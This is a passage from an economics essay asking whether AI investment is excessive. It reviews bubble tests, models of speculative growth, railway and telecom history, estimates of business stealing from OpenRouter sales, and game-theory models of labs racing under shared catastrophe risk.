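The third step tests whether a price rises faster the higher it already is. Explosive growth in profits can produce the same pattern, so one suggestion is to test the ratio of price to sales as well. The second step is just as sensitive to assumptions. If Anthropic reaches $380bn of revenue in five years, its current price is about right with a 30 per cent margin and a price of 25 times profit. With the same revenue but a 20 per cent margin and a price of 15 times profit, the current price is two and a half times what it should be.

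Wang and Chen sort parts of the AI industry into "buildout", "boom", "bubble risk" and "fragile bubble", depending on how well profits support prices. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with localised bubbles. Bubble risk is greatest among highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. It is smaller among the leading infrastructure companies, which have large revenues and high margins.

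That is a sensible judgement, but Wang and Chen only summarised existing evidence and set out a design for future research, without carrying out the tests. Their verdict is also hard to disprove, since almost every boom includes some overpriced companies. Later events fit their ranking only partly. Suppliers lost trillions in market value after June, while Anthropic, one of the private labs Wang and Chen had worried about, went public at a high price.

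### Storm's case that the build-out must fail

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, went much further in December 2025. He argued that the build-out was certain to fail because customers would not pay enough, borrowing would become unsustainable, suppliers could not build fast enough, and making models larger no longer improved them much.

His claim about revenue now looks wrong. He cited an estimate that OpenAI had spent at least $12.4bn on answering users' requests over seven quarters, against revenue of at least $6.8bn, and concluded that revenue would cover this cost "approximately never". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times its entire compute bill, including research. OpenAI's losses still exceeded its revenue, but they also included research. Continuum Economics' *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?* calls the labs' business revenue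 in the first half "explosive", but adds that some companies want to control their AI bills.

Storm also relied on JPMorgan's estimate that the AI industry needs $650bn of revenue a year to earn 10 per cent on its investment through 2030, which he at one point treats as a target for OpenAI alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $108bn by the third quarter of 2026. Their revenue would have to grow 57 per cent a year to reach $650bn in four years, which is demanding but far from impossible, and other companies' AI revenue also counts towards the total. The weaker claim that many data-centre owners will lose money is still credible. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9tn short of what these owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

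Storm was wrong about model progress. He said that the labs' strategy of building ever larger models was "hitting a wall", and cited a METR study in which programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. But models improved quickly throughout 2026, and METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn found that progress was speeding up. Storm had a point about size, since Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better methods, although labs need computing power to find those methods.

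He expected Chinese models to undercut the American labs, citing prices of $0.14 per million tokens for DeepSeek's R1 and $7.50 for OpenAI's o1. Prices fell in 2026, but the leading Chinese companies still earned far less from AI than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Storm was more accurate about borrowing and physical shortages. Companies borrowed huge sums, and late suppliers delayed Microsoft. But the five hyperscalers are still on course to double their capex in 2026. His argument is also inconsistent, because he predicts a glut of computing but also that companies will be unable to build the data centres that would cause it.

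### How a mistaken boom can leave useful capital

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a third possibility besides a justified boom and a wasteful bubble. In his model, high share prices encourage firms to invest. As AI capital accumulates, more income goes to its owners, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger stock of capital affordable.

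The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital. If it starts at the low level and everyone's beliefs are correct, it stays there, because the high level can sustain itself only once enough capital is in place. Temporary optimism can carry it across. Investors begin by expecting an extra return x₀ that doesn't exist, and they learn from experience. After t years, the extra return they expect has fallen to

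x₀/(1 + h₀t),

where h₀ is how fast they learn at the start.

In a made-up case, investors begin by expecting an extra 6 percentage points a year. Installing enough capital takes three years, and the expectation must stay above 3 points throughout. If h₀ is 0.25, the expectation is still 3.4 points after three years and the boom succeeds. If h₀ is 1, the expectation falls to 3 points after one year and the boom collapses.

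In a successful boom, share prices still fall, but the capital remains and wages stay higher, even though workers get a smaller share of total income. In a failed one, capital gradually shrinks to its original level. Wages never fall below their starting level in either case. Capital owners bear the risk, because they consume less to pay for the investment and then hold shares that lose value.

All investors in the model share the same belief, so the bubble involves no race. Caballero offers the model as an illustration and does not estimate whether AI has enough capital to succeed. The model also depends on richer owners saving more. Without that effect, the economy can usually settle at only one level.

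Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after past investment booms, with little sign of faster growth over the following years. This doesn't refute Caballero, who predicts a larger economy, not one that keeps growing faster. But the good outcome in Caballero's model also requires AI capital to save more in wages each year than it loses in value through wear. If equipment loses a quarter of its value a year, $100 of it must save more than about $25 in wages annually. For railway track that loses 3 per cent a year, the figure would be about $3.

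### When optimism offsets too little investment

Overvaluation can also help if developers capture only a small share of the value they create. They then invest too little, and excessive optimism may bring them closer to the right amount. To illustrate, suppose that the four firms in the earlier example with diminishing returns overestimate the value of research by 43 per cent.

| Captured share φ | Spending with correct beliefs (multiple of efficient level) | Spending with optimism | Net benefit with correct beliefs (share of best possible) | Net benefit with optimism |
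|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.57 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 95% | 44% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 44% | −125% |

In every row, the firms get back only 80 cents for each dollar they spend. When φ is 0.4, this mistake produces the best possible result for society, but when φ is 1, it leaves society worse off than if the research had not been done. Investors' losses therefore don't show whether society lost.

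Relying on a bubble to correct underinvestment would be unwise unless φ were known to be low. In this example, optimism raises the net benefit by 9 percentage points when φ is 0.4 but lowers it by 51 points when φ is 0.7.

### Railways and telecoms

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Railway construction peaked at about 7 per cent of national income in 1847. Relative to the economy, that was about three times the hyperscalers' forecast capital spending for 2026, although Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) describes the AI boom as having dwarfed the spread of the railways.

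The investors' losses did not measure the cost to society. Someone who paid £100 for shares at the peak and held them until 1850 lost about £67, but whoever sold them kept the £100. Meanwhile, passengers and freight customers gained a great deal. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that moving the traffic of 1865 without railways would have cost an extra 7 to 11 per cent of national income. That overstates the gain, because people would have travelled less at higher prices, and the estimate also covers lines built before and after the mania.

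A valuable network can still be too large. In *The World's First Railway System* (2009), Mark Casson calculated that about 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have done the work of the 20,000 miles Britain eventually had. He blamed much of the excess on rivalry between companies and towns. Planners in the 1840s didn't have his hindsight, but if he is roughly right, about a third of the track added little, even though the railways as a whole were a great success.

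Investors can lose far more in a crash than the boom used up in resources, as the US telecoms crash shows. Telecoms shares lost about $2tn in value in roughly two years after their peak in 2000. Investment at the height of the boom was about 1.5 per cent of GDP, or $150bn a year. Even five years at that rate would have cost $750bn, so most of the $2tn can't have been wasted cable and equipment. The recession that followed added real losses, including the output of people who lost their jobs.

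By common estimates, companies were using less than 5 per cent of their long-distance fibre after the crash, though much of the rest came into use later. A cable that lasts 30 years and sits idle for the first five loses about a sixth of its useful life. If two thirds of an AI campus's cost is chips that last five years and the rest is buildings that last 20, five idle years would waste about 75 per cent of the investment.

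In 2026, though, AI chips were in use and scarce enough for rental prices to rise. If a glut did come, the chips' short lives would help to end it. Telecoms companies had to wait years for demand to catch up with their fibre, whereas hyperscalers could get rid of much of their excess computing within a few years by not replacing old chips.

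## Estimating the gap between private and social return

Two papers from 2026 directly estimate whether firms invest more in AI than is best for society. One finds that firms invest about one and a half times as much as they should, and the other finds that labs invest too little.

### A contest for a few dominant positions

The higher estimate comes from Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race*, which models the build-out as a contest where a few dominant firms take most of the revenue. As in the patent races, each firm ignores the harm its spending does to rivals, so the firms together invest more than the technology returns.

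Timing makes this worse because a firm can get a head start by committing money early, through debt or circular deals, before anybody knows how productive AI will be. If AI disappoints, indebted firms have to sell data centres and chips that have few other uses, and prices fall further because many firms are selling at once. One firm's failure can also hurt the companies that invested in it. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, though part of the sellers' loss is a transfer to whoever buys their assets cheaply.

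Rungcharoenkitkul fitted the model to company accounts and disclosed deals. These sources show how much firms invest and borrow, and who finances whom, but not how much customers would increase their purchases of computing if it were cheaper. The result is very sensitive to that response. The figure of 1.5 comes from a baseline that *The AI investment race* describes as conservative. The figure rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases.

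A made-up market shows why elasticity matters. Four firms of equal size together sell $100bn of computing a year, and one of them expands its capacity by 10 per cent. Prices have to fall a little before customers will use the extra capacity.

| | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in price | −1.2% | −2.0% |
| Expanding firm's extra revenue | $2.16bn | $1.94bn |
| Rivals' lost revenue | $0.92bn | $1.53bn |
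| Industry's extra revenue | $1.24bn | $0.41bn |

The expanding firm earns nearly the same amount in either case, so its incentive to build is similar. But the industry as a whole gains only a third as much when demand is less elastic.

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) uses a contest model by the same author to estimate the AI sector's net surplus if firms commit between $2tn and $4.5tn from 2025 to 2030. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes investment up. It could become negative if productivity drops by half and part of the financing unwinds.

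In that calculation, surplus is revenue minus capex and debt service. This leaves out whatever customers gain without paying for it, and it counts interest as a cost, although interest is a transfer to lenders. *The AI investment race* says it compares investment with the social return, which should include customers' gains. But if it also measures that return by revenue, its figure of 1.5 compares actual spending with the level that would be best for the industry, and the best level for society could be much higher.

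### What sales on OpenRouter show

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use sales data to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly companies that build applications on AI models. These customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee.

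The researchers reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 using Internet Archive copies of OpenRouter's public rankings and, for the most recent months, OpenRouter's official data. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers. They measured each version's capability by combining test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

A version is a fixed set of trained weights, so its capabilities don't change after release. If it loses customers, the main reason is probably that something better has come along. Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of available models when it was released. Counting from its fourth week on sale, a typical frontier version lost half of its share of marketplace revenue within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4 per cent of its early share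 left. The decline was fastest in programming, but in translation frontier versions lost no share during their first year.

Identifying who gained the lost share was harder, because a version's share can fall either when it becomes less attractive or when the alternatives improve. The researchers assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, stayed as attractive as before, so if those versions all lost share in the same week, the alternatives must have improved. On this assumption, rivals' newer versions accounted for 84 per cent of a frontier version's decline in its first year, the developer's own newer versions for 14 per cent, and price cuts on older models for almost none.

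The 84 per cent estimate rests on only 28 versions that were still selling after a year, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 112 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 because other changes may partly offset the loss to rivals. If customers see one developer's models as close substitutes for each other, the developer's own newer versions account for about a third of the decline, but rivals are still the main cause.

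A version can lose market share without losing sales, so these figures are weaker evidence of business stealing than they appear. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. As a result, the median version still on sale after a year was earning only 8 per cent less than in its fourth week. But OpenRouter grew faster than the labs did. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

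A developer can also win back with its next model what it lost with the last one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40 to 50 per cent a year, compared with 96 per cent for a single version.

They also calculate that at least three quarters of what labs spend on new versions each year replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. That spending isn't necessarily wasted, because the customers who switched to a competitor got something better. After adjusting for quality, the price of using AI fell 71 per cent a year, mainly because new versions offered more for the money. Whether the labs spent too much depends on how rivals' losses compare with customers' gains.

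### Where the ratio of 0.74 comes from

The researchers made that comparison with a standard model of how buyers choose between products. Each version has an attractiveness

a = e^(θK)/p^λ,

where K is its capability and p is its price. The numbers θ and λ measure how much buyers care about capability and price. A version's share of the market is its own a divided by the sum of everyone's, including an "outside option". In the theory, the outside option is an open-weight model sold at cost. In the data, it consists of free versions, small models and models that the researchers couldn't match to test results.

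The estimate of θ is 2.74, with K measured in standard deviations, so a version one standard deviation better than an otherwise identical one gets about fifteen times the sales. An improved version takes customers from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's size.

For the main result, Zhang and colleagues use three equal labs, each with a share s of 0.27, and an outside option with a share s₀ of 0.19. If one lab improves its model and wins 100 new customers, 74 of them come from the other two labs and 26 from the outside option. That is the ratio in the paper:

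(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s) = 0.54/0.73 = 0.74.

The rivals lose their profit on 74 customers. Nobody loses profit on the other 26, because the outside option earns none.

The benefit customers get without paying for it equals the lab's profit on all 100 new customers. If the improvement is worth one cent to buyers on each unit they use, it attracts the same new customers as a one-cent price cut. A lab that has already chosen its most profitable price gains nothing from such a cut, so its profit on the new customers must equal the total it would lose by charging one cent less on existing sales. If the lab improves the model without changing the price, its existing customers gain that same total. Business stealing is therefore 74 per cent of the uncaptured benefit.

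The paper's estimates imply that when a small improvement earns the lab an extra dollar of profit, about 67 cents of it comes from new customers and 33 cents from existing customers who use more. Rivals lose 49 cents, and customers gain 67 cents of value beyond what they pay. Society's total gain is about $1.17, which agrees with the paper's statement that a planner would value the improvement 17 per cent more than the lab does.

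Buyers' sensitivity to capability, θ, drops out of the ratio. If buyers care more about quality, an improvement takes more business from rivals and benefits customers more, in the same proportion. So we can't judge whether labs invest too much from how fast models lose market share, even though that is the paper's most striking finding.

### How far the result can be trusted

The direction of the main result follows from the assumptions rather than the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, under their pricing rule, the ratio is always below one if there is any outside option. A lab that wins 100 customers can't take more than 100 from its competitors. The data could therefore be used only to estimate how far below one the ratio was.

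The ratio could exceed one if rivals made more profit per customer than the improving lab. If they made 50 per cent more, the ratio would rise from 0.74 to 1.11. A cheap imitator that takes customers from an expensive leader could therefore invest too much, even if the leader invests too little.

The researchers also calculated the ratio without the pricing rule, by multiplying λ by the profit margin and the rivals' combined share of 0.54. This ratio can exceed one, but it requires a reliable estimate of λ, and their five estimates differed.

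| Source of λ | λ | Ratio at a 60% margin | Ratio at an 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models with different prices | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Sales after a model's own price changes | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Treating one developer's models as closer substitutes | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Working back from profit margins | 1.87 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| How prices vary with quality (upper value) | 2.05 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

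The lowest estimate is hard to believe because it implies that a lab could raise its price by 10 per cent and lose only about 7 per cent of its customers, which would mean that every lab is charging too little. It is probably too low because expensive models have strengths that the tests miss and that keep customers from leaving.

A real experiment with prices would settle the value of λ, but the researchers didn't find one. They looked at January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released models far cheaper than its competitors'. The competitors' prices hardly changed, and the same method gave similar answers in other eight-week periods when nothing special had happened. So λ could be anywhere from 0.69 to about 2.

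All the ratios in the table are below one, though the last is close to one. At the 85 per cent margin in Palazzolo's headline about Anthropic, business stealing would outweigh the uncaptured benefit if λ were above about 2.2. The margins are also uncertain. The paper's median of 73 per cent comes from open-weight models, for which the researchers could compare the developer's price with the lowest price another company charged for the same model. They couldn't do this for closed models, which matter most here.

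OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, which is a larger problem. They chose a service designed to make switching between models easy. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use a lab's own chatbot. The versions studied earned about $2.9bn on OpenRouter in more than two and a half years, while OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27bn in the third quarter of 2026.

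It is hard to say how including the missing customers would change the result. A company that has spent months building a model into its systems is slow to leave, so the lab can charge it more later. Higher margins would increase what rivals lose when they fail to win such a customer. But the labs would also compete harder to sign it up, offering discounts that give the customer some of the later profit.

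The main result also assumes that rivals don't respond. In the paper's demand model, when one lab improves its model, its rivals usually gain less from improving theirs, so they may cut back. Discouraging rivals is thus an extra reason to spend. To allow for such responses, Zhang and colleagues built a game in which labs choose when to release new models. The labs released less often than would be best for society, and a cartel would have released even less often. This supports the main result, although the game has a simple equilibrium only for some release costs.

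In the model, each closed lab would still lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year to open-weight alternatives if all of them stopped improving their AI systems. An agreement among the leading labs to hold back would therefore not protect their revenue for long on a marketplace like OpenRouter.

This calculation doesn't count it as waste when two labs each spend money finding the same method. The planner in the model chooses how much each lab spends but can't make labs share their methods or close one of them. So three labs could each be investing too little, even if two labs that shared their discoveries would do better than all three. The calculation also leaves out gains to imitators and users of the applications, which would strengthen the case that labs invest too little, and accident risk, which would weaken it.

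### Why the two estimates disagree

The two papers study different spending. *The AI investment race* mostly covers investment in data centres and chips for any purpose. Zhang and colleagues study the computing that labs use to improve their models. By the earlier central estimate, R&D at the frontier labs accounts for about 22 per cent of the capex, before subtracting supplier profit. Firms could be building more data centres than customers will need while doing too little research.

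The prizes also differ, because Rungcharoenkitkul's firms compete for a lasting place among a few dominant companies, while the OpenRouter study measures revenue from customers who can leave at short notice. If labs are losing money now to dominate the market later, current sales understate the prize. But the top position has changed hands repeatedly, and a lead that shrinks by 40 to 50 per cent a year is hardly lasting. Rungcharoenkitkul's description will fit better if AI research speeds up most at the lab already ahead.

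The estimated gap probably depends most on what each paper counts as a benefit to others. In the market with four computing firms, rivals lost revenue because the price fell, and customers gained what the rivals lost on existing sales. A calculation based on the industry's revenue includes the loss but not the gain.

The earlier example with diminishing returns shows how much difference this can make. The table uses four firms, a captured share of 0.5 (the share sellers get when demand has an elasticity of 2), and a socially optimal spending level of $100bn.

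| | Best for the industry | Four competing firms | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $25bn | $77bn | $100bn |
| Revenue | $50bn | $88bn | $100bn |
| Industry's profit | $25bn | $11bn | $0 |
| Customers' unpaid gain | $50bn | $88bn | $100bn |
| Total net benefit | $75bn | $98bn | $100bn |

The four firms' $77bn of spending looks three times too high if we count only revenue and costs, but about a quarter too low if we also count the benefits to customers.

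We can use the same example to convert each paper's result into a captured share. The conversion is rough because neither paper uses this model, and the model assumes four firms and square-root returns.

| Estimate | Captured share φ | Spending as a multiple of the efficient level | Society's gain from the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI investment race*, less elastic demand | 0.99 | 3.0 | $0.58 |
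| *The AI investment race*, baseline | 0.70 | 1.5 | $0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues, main result | 0.50 | 0.76 | $1.15 |

The two main estimates of the captured share are 0.70 and 0.50, on either side of the break-even point of 0.57. The difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in either one. In this example, society loses only 5 per cent of the achievable net benefit at 0.70 and about 2 per cent at 0.50. The loss would be serious only if developers captured nearly everything, roughly as in the estimate for less elastic demand.

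The papers may not conflict if the efficient level in *The AI investment race* is based on revenue alone. In the example, society's best level of spending is 1/φ² times the industry's. Spending 1.5 times the industry's best level would then be excessive for society only if φ were above 0.82, and spending three times that level only if φ were above 0.58. The OpenRouter study implies that φ, the captured share, is 0.50, in which case firms would be spending too little at both levels.

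The fall in prices suggests that the captured share is low. At a decline of 71 per cent a year, work that cost a customer $100 one year costs $29 the next. If the work is still worth $100 to the customer, developers collect 29 per cent of its value, and about 8 per cent a year later. That is well below what either paper implies, because competition keeps passing old gains on to customers. But the labs' research accounts for only part of the decline, since hardware has also become cheaper and better used. Many customers also buy the newest models, which cost more.

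The captured share may also rise if the market becomes more concentrated. The outside option's share on OpenRouter fell from 27 per cent before May 2025 to 15 per cent afterwards, which raised the ratio of business stealing to uncaptured benefit from 0.64 to 0.79. In the example, this raises the captured share from about 0.46 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues estimate that narrowing the gap between closed and open-weight models by 0.36 standard deviations of capability would lower the ratio to 0.51, which implies a captured share of about 0.40.

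### What other industries show

The best evidence on business stealing and uncaptured benefit comes from studies of ordinary corporate research. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, studied more than 700 US companies from 1981 to 2001. When a firm does more research, other firms can gain by learning from the results or lose customers to that firm. These effects are hard to separate when firms work on similar technologies and also compete for the same customers.

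The economists separated the two effects by measuring how close firms were in technology, based on the fields they patented in, and in the market, based on the industries they sold in. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in similar fields but sold mostly different products, whereas IBM and Apple were close in both ways. A company's productivity, patents and market value rose when technologically similar firms did more research, but its market value fell when its competitors did more.

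To check whether research caused these changes, Bloom and his colleagues used federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others. The OpenRouter study has no comparable source of variation in prices. The tax-credit test would be difficult to apply to AI labs, because most of the large US ones are in California and would get the same state credit at the same time.

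Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that $100 of extra research returned about $21 a year to the firm that paid for it and about $55 a year to the economy. After subtracting the 15 per cent of its value that they assumed research loses each year, the net returns are about 6 per cent to the firm and 40 per cent to the economy. The research took some business from rivals, but the gains to other firms were much larger. The social return is probably an underestimate, since it measures firms' output and misses much of what customers gain without paying.

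Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and found that the benefits to other firms were about as large as in the 1980s. They estimated a social return of about 58 per cent, roughly four times the private return of about 14 per cent. The benefits to other firms were temporarily larger during the digital technology boom of 1995 to 2004, which is encouraging for AI. In the four-firm example, the captured share would be about 0.22 using the 2013 estimates and about 0.13 using the 2019 estimates.

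Frontier AI might do worse than these averages because the labs look for similar methods and sell to the same customers, so they can take more business from each other than firms in a typical industry can. They also keep their methods secret, whereas a patent publishes the invention it protects.

The speed of the boom is a bigger reason for caution. The estimates are averages over decades, and the tax credits usually changed a company's research budget modestly, whereas Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If all the labs expand that quickly while chips and experienced researchers are scarce, the last dollar spent could produce much less than the average dollar did in ordinary research.

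Other features of AI, however, suggest a higher social return relative to the private return. Companies in almost every industry use it, and the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a leading lab has little time to charge for a discovery before others can use something similar. Bloom and his colleagues also found that larger firms' research benefited others more, because smaller firms tended to work in technical niches. The frontier labs are large, and many other developers work on closely related problems.

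AI would have to differ a great deal from ordinary research for the last dollar spent on it to be excessive. The 2013 estimates imply a social gain of about $2.60 for each dollar the investing firm receives. If 43 cents of that dollar comes at rivals' expense, as in the four-firm example, everyone else gains about $2.05 without paying for it. With the same loss to rivals, AI spending would be excessive only if that gain were below 43 cents, about a fifth as much. The OpenRouter estimates put the gain to application builders alone at 67 cents, not counting gains to the builders' customers or to imitators.

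## Adding the costs that fall on outsiders

Those estimates leave out harm to people who neither sell AI nor use it. A lab can earn its money back and please its customers but still spend too much, if its speed makes a disaster more likely or raises other people's electricity bills. Accident risk matters far more than electricity costs in judging whether the spending is excessive, though it is much harder to measure.

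### How much of a disaster a lab counts

Suppose a lab is worth $1.76tn, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Launching a model early would raise the probability of a $50tn disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so the expected cost to everyone is $50bn. Even if the disaster wiped out the company, its shareholders would bear only $1.76bn of that expected cost, or 3.5 per cent, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. A lab run purely for its shareholders would take the risk for any gain above $1.76bn.

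Real executives may also care about the public and their own lives. But competition weakens even the selfish reason for caution, because a careful lab can still lose everything in a disaster that a rival causes.

### Gan's breakdown of the motive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time. If any lab loses control of its AI, all three lose everything.

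Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to improve the industry's safety for a lab to accept it. The delay lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25 per cent because its income arrives later, and by another 2.5 per cent because a rival becomes more likely to win the market. The lab runs only one of the three projects that could go wrong, so slowing alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25 per cent.

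| Part of the 8.25 per cent | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Income arrives later |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 | Each lab ignores the safety its delay gives the other two |
| Contest | 7.5 | A lab that slows is less likely to win the market |

Labs that decided together would accept the delay for a cut of just 0.25 per cent, since none of them would lose ground to the others. (Gan's measure adds up the hazard over time. When the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a cut of 8.25 per cent lowers it by about 2 percentage points.)

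These differences have a very large effect on speed in the model. The takeoff time in the second row comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
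| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 per cent if the hazard externality is removed before it. The average is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will speed up for a smaller prize.

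Gan arrived at the 7.5 by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then making the contest strong enough to produce that result. It is not a measurement of how strongly labs want to win. The 75 per cent probability is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability is 25 per cent instead, the 8.25 falls to 1.7 and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent.

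Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 per cent, though they don't assume a full-speed takeoff as Gan does. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs spend more than half their computing on research, so the model can explain the assumed speed without a contest. The model supports the claim that labs would go faster than they would jointly choose, but it can't show how much of the extra speed comes from the prize.

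The common rule maximizes the labs' combined value. It leaves out both what customers gain from faster progress and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe, so it doesn't set the best pace for society either.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's baseline, if one lab permanently adopts the slow pace, a far bigger step than OpenAI's eleven-day pause, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

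### When danger makes firms slow down

Firms don't always race when a disaster would hurt them all. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

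In a made-up case, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, while safety advances half as fast. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, compared with 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety. The outcome then depends on the yearly risk of disaster from being past the threshold, which stays constant in this example:

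| Yearly risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race, because both earn more that way |
| 5% to 10% | Race if each expects the other to race, or hold back if each expects restraint |
| Above 10% | Stop racing constantly, because slowing pays even against a rival that always races |

The first row, where the risk is 4 per cent a year, may be the worst case for outsiders. Neither firm would want a joint slowdown, even if the disaster would kill people who own no shares in either company. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted society's losses.

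In the middle row, both firms prefer restraint if they can trust each other, so secrecy does the most damage there. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, and it gains more by cheating the longer it can hide. Outside evaluators such as METR could therefore help even without the power to punish a lab. But the model leaves out the cost of development, so it explains how fast firms develop AI, not how much they spend.

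More competitors can make matters worse even if total spending does not rise. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

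Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

Gan also finds that more labs make each one race harder, though each new lab in that model brings its own computing power. The reduction in hazard that a lab requires before accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 10.6 per cent with four. Extra competitors brought spending closer to the efficient level in the earlier case where developers captured only a small share of the value they created, but accident risk is a reason to want fewer competitors.

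### The break-even probability

Suppose reaching the next stage of AI a year sooner is worth $500bn to society, after paying for the research. Speed also raises the probability of a disaster that would cost L. The extra speed is worth having if it raises that probability by less than $500bn divided by L. For a $50tn disaster, the break-even rise is 1 percentage point.

| Loss in the disaster | Break-even rise in probability | Net benefit if the rise is 0.1 points | Net benefit if the rise is 1 point |
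|---|---|---|---|
| $5tn | 10 points | +$495bn | +$450bn |
| $50tn | 1 point | +$450bn | $0 |
| $500tn | 0.1 points | $0 | −$4.5tn |
| $8,000tn | 0.006 points | −$7.5tn | −$79.5tn |

The last row is the cost of 8 billion deaths, valued at $1m each. Two people who agree about everything the labs build and sell can still disagree about whether the spending is excessive, because one may be thinking of the second row and the other of the fourth.

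The relevant probability is the amount by which speed raises the risk of disaster, rather than the total risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster at any pace has no safety reason to slow down. But if someone puts the chance at 2 per cent and thinks an extra year would halve it, the costs and benefits of that delay are exactly equal for a $50tn loss.

Gan's scenario implies much larger increases. The best common rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most a year cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. Going a year faster would then be a mistake if a catastrophe would cause a loss above $1.8tn, which is only slightly more than Anthropic's market value. In the 25 per cent case, the first month of joint delay cuts the probability by about 1.3 points. At the same rate, a month of speed is worth $42bn, so the delay is worthwhile if the loss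 exceeds about $3.3tn.

A very small increase in the risk of disaster would cancel the net gain implied by the earlier estimates of business stealing and uncaptured benefit. If society gets $1.15 from the last dollar of research, as the OpenRouter data implied, the last $10bn brings a net gain of $1.5bn. A rise of 0.003 percentage points in the probability of a $50tn disaster would cancel that gain. If the return is instead $2.60, as studies of ordinary corporate research implied, the break-even rise is still only about 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can measure changes that small, so this part of the conclusion has to rest on judgment.

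### Electricity bills

The best figures on electricity come from PJM, a US grid operator that serves 66 million people. It holds auctions, usually years ahead, to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centres accounted for $6.3bn of the $16.4bn cost of the latest auction, according to BTW Media. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4bn of $63.6bn, or 46 per cent.

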